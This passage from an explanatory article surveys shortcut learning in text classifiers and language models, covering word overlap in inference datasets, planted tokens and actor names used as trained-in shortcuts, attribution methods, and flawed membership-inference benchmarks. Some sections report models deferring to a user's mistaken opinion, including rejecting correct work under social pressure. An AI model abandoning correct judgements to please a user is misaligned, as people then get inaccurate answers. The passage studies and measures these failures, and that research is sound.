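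Four networks, including BERT, scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the premise implied the hypothesis. When it didn't, most of their scores were below 10%. Guessing would have given 50%, so scores this low are good evidence that the networks followed the rule. BERT, for example, always predicted that a sentence like "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge".

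The sentences weren't easy for people either. Online workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), so they weren't following the networks' rule.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs of the same types to the training data, about 8% of its original size. The retrained networks generally did very well on HANS, except for a model that ignores word order, which still failed where order decides the answer. The improvement also didn't always extend to sentence types missing from the added pairs. When the researchers left out the passive premises that implied their hypotheses but kept those that didn't, BERT got 0% on the missing type, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies its hypothesis.

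Without such additions, BERT still fails in the same way. In *UNMASK*, it was right on 9.5% of the overlap pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. Overlap may influence much larger models as well. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and found that they tended to do better on inferences involving metaphor when the two sentences were shorter and shared more words. This is only a correlation, and such pairs may simply be easier.

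### Cues without a row in the table

A linear classifier on single words can't learn the overlap rule at all, even if it counts the words of the premise and the hypothesis separately. Take the premise "The judge slept" and the hypothesis "The actor slept", and let each noun be either "judge" or "actor". Suppose "judge" and "actor" have weights a and b in the premise, and c and d in the hypothesis. All other words are the same throughout, so only these weights can make the scores differ:

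| Premise | Hypothesis | Same noun? | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge slept | The judge slept | yes | a + c |
| The actor slept | The actor slept | yes | b + d |
| The judge slept | The actor slept | no | a + d |
| The actor slept | The judge slept | no | b + c |

The scores of the two rows with the same noun add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two rows with different nouns. The classifier therefore cannot score both matching pairs above its threshold and both others below it, because that would require the first sum to be larger, and the two sums are equal for any choice of weights.

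Adding a feature for the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise solves the problem. This share is 1 for the matching pairs and 2/3 for the others, and the classifier can give it a weight like any word. Another option is to add a feature for each combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word, such as "judge" with "actor". These combinations are more specific, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million of them.

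*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, tested both kinds of feature. A classifier that used only word overlap, the difference in length and a measure of shared word sequences labelled 50.4% of the test pairs correctly. Adding the hypothesis's words and pairs of neighbouring words, along with combinations of one word from each sentence, raised this to 71.6%. Adding combinations of one pair of neighbouring words from each sentence raised it to 78.2%, slightly above the best neural network in the paper (77.6%). People can still read such features. For example, after training on 100 examples, one of the largest weights was for "playing" in the premise combined with "outside" in the hypothesis, which counted as evidence of implication.

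On SNLI, overlap was less predictive than the hypothesis alone, which gave fastText 67.0%. The opposite is true of SICK, an older dataset whose builders made sentence pairs with rules and had people label them. A classifier in *SciNLI* (2022) got 51.4% on SICK from the single words of the second sentence and 71.9% from overlap and length. Someone who looked for spurious features in the word weights of a classifier trained on SICK would find little and could wrongly conclude that the dataset had no simple cues.

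Added features go only part of the way for other cues too:

| Cue | Example | Added features | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two texts | every hypothesis word is in the premise | share of words in common | whether the words play the same role |
| Word order | who called whom | pairs of neighbouring words | a passive, where the order changes but the meaning doesn't |
| Scope of a negation | "not disappointing" | pairs of neighbouring words | "not" several words before the word it affects |
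| Position | which of two names comes first | separate counts for each position | text that doesn't divide into fixed positions |

The SNLI paper shows the limits of neighbouring pairs. One premise describes a German shepherd biting a man in protective padding, and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog". All the models in the paper accepted this as implied, including the classifier that used combinations of word pairs. A word's scope can also extend over a whole clause. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" implies neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced, because it begins with "if". BERT got 49% of the HANS pairs right when the hypothesis was the clause after "if", and 0% when it was the other clause.

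Some cues lie in a sentence's grammatical pattern, which can occur with almost any words, so no particular word has to stand out. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models can associate a pattern with a subject such as geography. To detect this, the paper replaces the words in a familiar pattern with synonyms, antonyms or awkward phrasing. A model that does well on all the versions within the usual subject, but worse when the pattern appears with another subject, was probably relying on the pattern.

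Reading the weights can miss a shortcut based on text length. In a classifier on raw word counts, a tiny equal weight on every word adds up to a measure of length, but these weights don't stand out in a sorted list. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that length acted as a shortcut in datasets for detecting fake news and sarcasm in three languages, including Urdu. A random split hid this, so the paper recommends testing on at least one other dataset and checking accuracy again with length held constant.

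### Misinformation detectors that learned a style

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, created shortcuts on purpose to see which misinformation detectors would learn them. They had a language model rewrite true and false texts in different styles, for example with simple or complex words. In the training data, one style went mostly with false texts and the other with true ones. The test data reversed this. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets for two detectors trained on the texts and two language models that only received instructions:

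| Detector | Ordinary test | Word choice reversed | Sentiment reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| Mistral, instructed | 53.9% | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3, instructed | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.6% |

DeBERTa scored 6.4% on a question with two possible answers, so it had in effect become a good detector of word choice. A reversal this complete is unlikely outside an experiment, but the cue doesn't have to be artificial. In a collection of rumours called Pheme, the researchers left the texts unchanged and chose training and test examples so that the link between sentiment and truth changed between the two sets. DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size.

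Wan and colleagues call the instructed models robust, but these models never saw the training texts, so they couldn't have learned the planted link. Their accuracy was also low to begin with. The comparison suggests that training on biased data caused the collapse. It can't show that large models are immune to shortcuts, since they may have learned some in their own earlier training.

### Position, fame and the size of the model

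In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open language models thousands of questions comparing rivers, buildings, cities and other things, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked for each length or height separately. Those numbers implied the right answer considerably more often than the models gave it when they compared the two things directly, so the models often failed to use knowledge they had.

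To find out what the models used instead, the researchers selected questions in which each possible cue was right half of the time and independent of the others. The order of the names had the largest effect. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model preferred. Popularity had a smaller effect, with accuracy about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high, depending on the model, when the more popular thing was also the larger one.

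Lehmann and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to predict each model's choices from two features: whether the first thing was the more popular one, and whether its name was more closely associated with words like "longest". The intercept captured any preference for the first or second position. For the smallest models, this regression predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Its few weights describe a language model's habits, but only for cues the researchers had thought of.

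Larger models relied on the cues less. Models with 32 billion parameters tended to follow their own numbers when those numbers were accurate, while models with 7 or 8 billion did not. This explains how larger models could give better answers even when a smaller model had more accurate numbers. But order still affected every model in the study. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made models of all sizes use their numbers more and narrowed the gap between large and small models.

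### A stated opinion as evidence

A user's opinion can also be a shortcut, because people are often right about their own work. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They ended each solution with one of three sentences, in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect or was unsure. They designed the test so that the user's opinions were mostly wrong.

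Without any extra training, the models had an average AUC of 0.113, so they usually ranked incorrect solutions above correct ones. Averaging each model's judgement over all three opinions raised the AUC to 0.609, and deleting the opinion raised it to 0.619. Even with no opinion to follow, these models weren't good at grading this work, which may partly explain why they relied so heavily on the user's opinion. The same models depended much less on gender when they sorted biographies into attorneys and paralegals. Averaging over versions of each biography with the gender changed raised the AUC only from 0.762 to 0.792.

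Matton and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, an opinion acts on a trained model just as a word's weight acts in a logistic regression:

log-odds of "correct" = log-odds from the solution alone + constant for the opinion

The constant is the logarithm of the ratio between the opinion's frequency among correct solutions and its frequency among incorrect ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained the models on data in which one opinion came with 95% of the solutions in one class and 5% of those in the other. Its constant is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.9 if it is rarer among correct solutions and 2.9 if it is more common among them. The two remaining opinions split the rest equally, so each has a constant of the same size and opposite sign. Changing the first opinion to one of the others should therefore multiply or divide the odds by 19 × 19 = 361. Averaging over the opinions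 removes this effect without changing how the solutions themselves would rank.

In mathematics, the user's request can also determine what a model tries to prove. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false statements to prove. To test whether a model might have believed these statements, the paper asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite, and it tried to in 97.7% of cases. The paper takes this as clear evidence that the request determined the behaviour. The model did follow the request in both directions, but the result doesn't show that it knew which statement was true.

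*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by first checking whether each model can solve the problem. It gave thirteen language models 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of them. A simulated student then presented a correct solution, insisted that it was wrong because friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

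Models rejected the student's correct work on 1.6% to 50.0% of the problems they had solved themselves, depending on the model. The leading models almost always defended the work, so current systems can resist this pressure, but a model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted whether it would. The student's message is also real evidence that the work is wrong, since a professor who disagrees with a student is usually right. The researchers never asked a neutral question about the correct solutions, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

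### Answering picture questions without the picture

For questions about pictures, the equivalent of hiding the premise is removing the image. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models this way on questions about diagrams. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers had already discarded questions that a model could answer without the diagram, but the tested models still used cues in the wording of the questions and options. Chi and colleagues call this the Clever Hans shortcut and estimate its size at about 15 percentage points. Larger models depended on it slightly less, but they still used it. When a Llama model with 90 billion parameters was asked which colour stood for a television channel in a graph it couldn't see, it reasoned that the colour would be distinctive and correctly chose teal.

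Sometimes a question's wording alone reveals whether it can be answered. Some benchmarks include questions that can't be answered from the picture, to test whether a model will decline. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise these questions from their text alone. On one part of an existing benchmark, the AUC was 1.00, because the benchmark's builders had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard phrases. In part of another benchmark, the pictures alone were enough to identify the unanswerable questions, because masking had left visible traces. On the paper's own set of 300 questions, designed to avoid such cues, the text classifiers had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

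In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks without the pictures. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues removed the 9,465 questions (40.7%) that the models answered correctly more than half of the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions.

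Not all of these questions contained a leak. A model can sometimes answer a question about a diagram from knowledge of the subject, as a well-read student could. Such a question doesn't test vision, but the basis for the answer may be sound. Yuan and colleagues removed these questions, along with others that were too easy for nearly all models or had faulty answers, and the ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings.

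*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) shows that benchmark questions can be written to depend on the picture. Without the image, six open models lost between 34 and 61 percentage points on the benchmark's basic questions, and no type of question remained easy to answer from the text. The paper didn't repeat this check with proprietary models, partly because of the cost, so their higher scores could reflect either less reliance on the text or greater general ability.

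## Whether a neural classifier relies on the words a table lists

A weight table shows which cues a dataset offers to a linear classifier, but a neural network trained on the same texts may ignore some of those cues and use others that no list of words could contain. To learn which cues the network relies on, researchers have to test the network itself, usually by editing its inputs or by scoring how much each word influences its output.

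### Cues that a network can override

Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do much better than guessing on SNLI. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) thought it premature to conclude from this, as many researchers had, that models trained on such data don't reason about both sentences. A person who had to learn the task without the premises would have to rely on giveaways in the hypotheses, but might learn it properly if they saw both.

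Srikanth and Rudinger chose test examples that a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, or a bag-of-words classifier, had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis the same, so any cue in the hypothesis still pointed to the old label. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, while the new one has her sitting on an ox in the Sahara, which implies it.

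RoBERTa, trained on both sentences in the usual way, gave the new label for about 73% of 300 edited SNLI pairs. A bag-of-words classifier that also read both sentences did so for 16%. The 16% is low partly because the set included many pairs that this classifier had labelled correctly before the edit, but RoBERTa clearly depended less on the cues.

RoBERTa did worst when the label changed from neutral to implied, getting only 42% right. It may have kept treating the added details typical of neutral hypotheses as a sign of neutrality, even after the new premise confirmed them. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good score from the hypothesis alone suggests that a model might ignore the premise but doesn't prove it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the comparison on more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on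 such cues, depending on the task and the data.

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ranked the words in MNLI by how strongly and how often they went with a label, then scored how much each word contributed to BERT's predictions. In 25.3% of the training examples, the word with the highest score was in the top 5% of the list. They interpret this as heavy reliance on superficial words, but note that the top of the list consists largely of stop words, negations and punctuation, which occur in almost every sentence. A word picked at random might fall in the top 5% about as often, and they give no such baseline.

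### From a suspicious pattern to a tested one

*UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, describes a program that looks for cues in a dataset and then tests whether a particular classifier uses them:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
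2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high among examples with the pattern as among the rest. The association must be significant in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%.
3. A screen examines the cases where the pattern is present but the true label is a different one from the label it suggests. The pattern passes if the classifier predicts the suggested label more often there than it does without the pattern.
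4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the edited text without seeing the original label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the edits lower the probability of the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average, at a significance level of 0.01.

On MNLI, the first step produced 625 proposals. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the filter selected ten. One of the ten is whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. About 53% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the rest. The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio for "never" alone, but its results give it for the whole list. The ratio describes only the data, so it would be the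 same even for a network that never used negation as a shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older models whose weaknesses on MNLI earlier research had already established. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Models that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three words in both sentences | implied | 3.49 | 15.0 | both |
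| Over half of the shorter sentence's words are shared | implied | 3.18 | 13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words are shared | implied | 3.08 | 11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | both |
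| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

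BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The four patterns with the largest effects concern shared words and length, so a word table has no row for them. The odds ratio predicted the size of the effect poorly. The pattern with the largest effect on BERT had a ratio of only 3.49.

The nine patterns amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three measure word overlap and five involve negations or other absolute words. The remaining one is length. When several patterns occurred in the same example, the edits removed them together, so the fall in probability measured for a pattern is an upper bound on the effect of that pattern alone.

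The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks for Ravuru and Srivastava's point that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance, though the point is true in general. The fall of 7.4 points is about the same as the 7.9 for negation words, which passed. But the negation test had 421 examples and this one had only 27, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably (Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance at 34%). Every hypothesis that fits this pattern also contains a word from the negation list, on which BERT does rely. It would be surprising if BERT didn't rely on those words only when the premise contained "always", "all" or "every".

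An edit can also pass the code's check without removing the pattern. In one hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". In the accepted edit, such temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The code found no negation because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A network that responds to negation in general would still respond to "cannot", so edits like this can understate its reliance on negation. A human reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits from MNLI and a second dataset found that 94 kept the true label and 98 had removed the pattern as intended.

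Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the program can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. They also acknowledge that an edit can't leave everything else in a text unchanged, so some of the measured effect may come from other changes.

### Sentiment words and insults

The same program found ten patterns in IMDB film reviews and ten in SST-2, a collection of sentences from reviews. All were lists of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with an average odds ratio of about 5. None contained the name of a director or actor. Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none passed. Removing them changed the probability by an average of only 0.7 points for IMDB and 0.3 for SST-2.

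Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because the task is about opinion words. They also conclude that BERT had learned to ignore these words, but that doesn't follow, because the edited review has to stay favourable. It must therefore still contain other praise, and BERT may be just as certain without the missing word.

Suppose a linear classifier with known weights gives a favourable review a score of 6, of which "superb" contributes 1.5. Removing the word lowers the score to 4.5 and divides the odds by about 4.5, but the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.9%. That drop is well under the 3-point threshold, so the test would wrongly indicate that the classifier doesn't rely on "superb", despite the word's weight of 1.5. Measuring the change in log-odds instead would avoid this mistake.

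The results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, also count against the explanation that BERT ignores words that belong to the task. Insults are as much a part of toxicity as "superb" is of praise, yet removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect of any pattern. A more likely explanation is that one insult can decide how a comment is labelled, while reviewers usually express their opinion more than once. The test therefore measures how much predictions depend on a pattern, and someone still has to judge whether the pattern is spurious.

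### Retraining with the patterns

Because each pattern is a piece of code, it can sort the training data into majority and minority groups without human labelling. In their most successful method on MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT together with a small model whose only input was which patterns were present. This left BERT less to gain from learning the patterns itself. They also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Accuracy on HANS, a test set designed so that the overlap rule fails, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about a point. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

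The runs behind these averages differed widely. On the HANS pairs where all the words overlap but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across three runs.

For CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which are the toxic and the harmless comments mentioning each of eight identities. Refitting only BERT's final layer on groups of equal size raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, which together covered all the identities except male and female.

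A list of single words did less well here than the code patterns. The ten words most strongly associated with toxicity by pointwise mutual information were all insults, so they covered none of the eight identities. Groups based on such words raised accuracy on the worst group to 64.8%, or 68.2% after the statistical filter. The word list did better with the other retraining method, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the code patterns, so better patterns didn't always produce a better classifier.

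The first two steps of the program don't need a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava ran them on RewardBench2, which tests reward models (models that score a language model's answers) by pairing better answers with worse ones. In one part, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being the worse one. Among the mathematics questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" went with the better answer, with an odds ratio of 22.7. In the safety part, apologetic words had an odds ratio of 25.5, but refusing a harmful request is often correct, and people apologise when they refuse. The study didn't test a reward model, so it doesn't show that one uses these patterns.

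### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

Reading further down a word table can turn up identity terms that are not in the top ten. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. From the words with the largest weights, they picked 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "jews", "women" and "black".

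To see whether BERT had the same fault, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these terms and assumed that none was hate speech, apart from quotations. The word-count classifier wrongly flagged 24% of the articles. BERT, which can take context into account, wrongly flagged 22%, so in this case the neural model shared the fault found in the linear table.

Kennedy and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to delete the 25 terms from all the texts. The other kept the terms but discouraged BERT from reacting to them on their own. To score a word's importance, they masked it and measured the change in BERT's hate score, averaged over many versions of the surrounding text that a language model had generated. They then added a penalty to the training:

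loss = classification error + α × (sum of the squared importance of each identity term)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The F1 scores below are for detecting hate speech on Gab:

| Classifier | F1 on Gab | *New York Times* articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 59.6 | 24.4% |
| Word counts, terms deleted | 53.4 | 10.3% |
| BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| BERT, terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% |
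| BERT, weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| BERT, strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

Deleting the terms more than halved the false alarms, but both classifiers then missed more hate speech, because much of it names a group. The strong penalty prevented as many false alarms as deletion did and lowered BERT's F1 by only about one point, less than the usual variation between training runs.

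Kennedy and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Ten of the terms also had large weights there, and the word-count classifier wrongly flagged 33% of the news articles, but BERT flagged only 8%. BERT still caught a similar share of the hateful sentences (54%, against 58%), so it wasn't simply flagging less of everything. Judging BERT by the word table would have been roughly right for the Gab model but would have greatly overestimated the fault in the Stormfront model.

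### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

Attribution methods, which seem to offer a neural counterpart to the weight table, score each word's influence on one prediction, but different methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared methods on a sentence from a film review. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word for BERT, two ranked it lowest and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that BERT was judging films by their actors could not have used these rankings to find out.

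To find out which methods were reliable, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts by adding made-up tokens to copies of some training texts and labelling each copy according to its tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant a favourable label and another an unfavourable one. In a harder version, both tokens were present and their order determined the label. Networks trained on these texts correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the tokens, while networks trained without the tokens correctly labelled 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important words in those texts.

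The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Both represent each word as a list of numbers. The gradient method measures how strongly the output would respond to small changes in those numbers, and a variant multiplies the response by the numbers themselves. Integrated gradients averages the responses along a path from a blank text to the real one. The fourth method was LIME. The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top for SST-2, using one of the better settings for each:

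| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size) | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

No method was best for both networks, and small choices within a method also mattered. The gradient method produces one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, and these numbers have to be combined into a single score. The method found 99% of the single tokens in BERT when the score was the overall size of these numbers, but about 40% when it was their average.

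These shortcuts were unusually easy targets because they were made-up tokens that always matched the correct label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used more realistic ones, inserting actors' names into film reviews and training GPT-2 on the reviews. Although the names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, GPT-2's accuracy on favourable reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with a name that had appeared only in unfavourable training reviews. Accuracy still fell by 4 points in a test where the names were even rarer and a fifth of the training reviews with each name had the opposite label.

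Eshuijs and colleagues traced this effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word's position to another. These heads detected the name and pushed the prediction towards its label. Switching them off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, and hardly affected accuracy on reviews with their original names. A score based on such heads separated the planted names from random ones more clearly than LIME did, and needed one run of the network instead of 3,000. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the score may mislead when a network has processed the whole sentence properly, because the information can then collect at the final full stop.

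### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which word to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where the spurious feature is unknown, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared explanations of these networks with explanations of normal ones.

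Someone who doesn't know about the tag may check only pictures without it, and on those the explanations gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong with the network. Some methods also highlighted a planted cue even when the network didn't rely on it. In a study with 200 people, none of the three kinds of explanation helped those who hadn't heard about the possible cues. Only one kind helped those who had, and only when the cues were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure success when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all.

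Someone reading text explanations faces the same risk if none of the documents they open contains the actor's name. A weight table lists the name regardless of which documents they open, but it describes the linear classifier rather than the neural one.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, built word tables that depend on the network. They worked with BERT and IMDB reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "6/10". Reversing the rating changed BERT's prediction for 34% of the test reviews, so BERT was using the ratings. For each test review, they found the training reviews that were most and least similar to it in BERT's internal representation, then fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. A number from 1 to 10 was among the regression's five highest-weighted words for 99% of the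 test reviews, compared with 78% when integrated gradients ranked the words.

The same general approach, looking for influential words in influential training examples, also found cues that nobody had reported. These included punctuation in a dataset of hateful tweets and, in a set of yes-or-no questions, the form of the question, such as whether one thing is "the same as" another. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend confirming each cue by changing it in the text and checking whether the prediction changes. They consider choosing the test examples the hardest part. The comparison on IMDB avoided that difficulty because every review in the test set contained a rating.

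## Word-count classifiers as a check on evaluation data for language models

A word-count classifier can show whether a neural network needed any special ability to get its score, though not which cues the network relies on. Suppose a program sorts true from false news with 90% accuracy, and its developers credit it with recognising false claims. They can train a logistic regression on word counts from the same texts and labels. If that reaches 88%, word counts alone are nearly enough to match the program's accuracy, and the largest weights will often show which words are responsible. Verma gives this as a reason for auditing the fake-news collection with linear models. When such a limited model already scores close to the maximum, a high score is no evidence of sophisticated inference.

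A high score from a word-count classifier shows only that the data contains a cue to the label. The language model may have ignored that cue and used the ability being tested, but its score can't prove this. If the classifier scores poorly, that rules out only cues carried by single words, so word order, line breaks or the overlap between two texts could still reveal the label.

A word-count classifier can do well even on sound data, since words like "superb" should predict a favourable review. The check is clearest when words should contain no information about the label, as in membership inference.

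### Texts that a model may have seen in training

Membership inference is the task of telling whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use it to check whether a model was trained on copyrighted books or benchmark questions. Researchers call the methods attacks because they could also expose private data. Most attacks depend on models predicting the next word better in texts they were trained on. The simplest attack measures the average prediction error, called the loss. Another, Zlib, compares the loss with how well a standard program compresses the text.

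Testing an attack requires texts from the training data (members) and texts from outside it (non-members). If a developer splits a collection at random and trains on one part, a classifier that never queries the model should have an AUC of 0.5. But few developers publish such a split, so researchers often collect non-members from texts newer than the model. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

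Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" baselines, which use only the texts and never query a model. One baseline labels a WikiMIA passage a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 94.7% for a bag-of-words classifier, 43.2% for the best published attack, which did query a model, and 5% for random guessing.

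Blind baselines, which classify text without querying the language model, beat the best reported attacks on all eight datasets in the study. The margin was less than one percentage point on three of them, but even a tie would be a problem, because an attack that can query the model should do better.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, independently ran a similar check. They trained a random forest on the counts of words that occurred in at least 5% of the training documents. The table compares its AUC with the best attack results that Das and colleagues had collected:

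| Dataset | Best reported attack | Word counts | Some of the most predictive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.84 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023, was |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, hadn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg (whole books) | 0.86 | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online, http |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.68 | 0.69 | mathcal, 2007, 2010, prove |

This list doesn't show which words indicate members, because a random forest, unlike a logistic regression, ranks words by importance without giving them a sign. Most of the words are still easy to explain. The years indicate when an event happened or which papers an article cites, and "didn" comes from "didn't", which was more common in one set of books because of a change in formatting.

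The Gutenberg books show how hard it is to match two sets of texts afterwards. The dataset's builders had chosen members and non-members from the same period, 1850 to 1910. But Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Das and colleagues noticed, for instance, that the ending of links to the web version had changed from ".htm" to ".html". Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, which should have removed most of this text. The AUC fell only to 0.89, and old spellings such as "mediæval" were now among the most predictive words.

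Even documents from one month apart can contain words that hint at their dates. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month.

These results show that the evaluations were faulty, but not that the attacks don't work. Tests on randomly split data are better evidence of whether they do. On the Pile, a public training collection with a random split, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 for seven kinds of text. They then tried eleven attacks on a model trained on the Pile, using lightly filtered data from the same split, and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.54. The attacks did better on random-looking passages that some of these researchers had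 planted in a model's training data for an earlier study. When a passage had occurred 1,000 times, the best attack had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for word counts. Attacks can therefore detect some heavily repeated text, even if they mostly fail on ordinary text.

### Newer membership benchmarks

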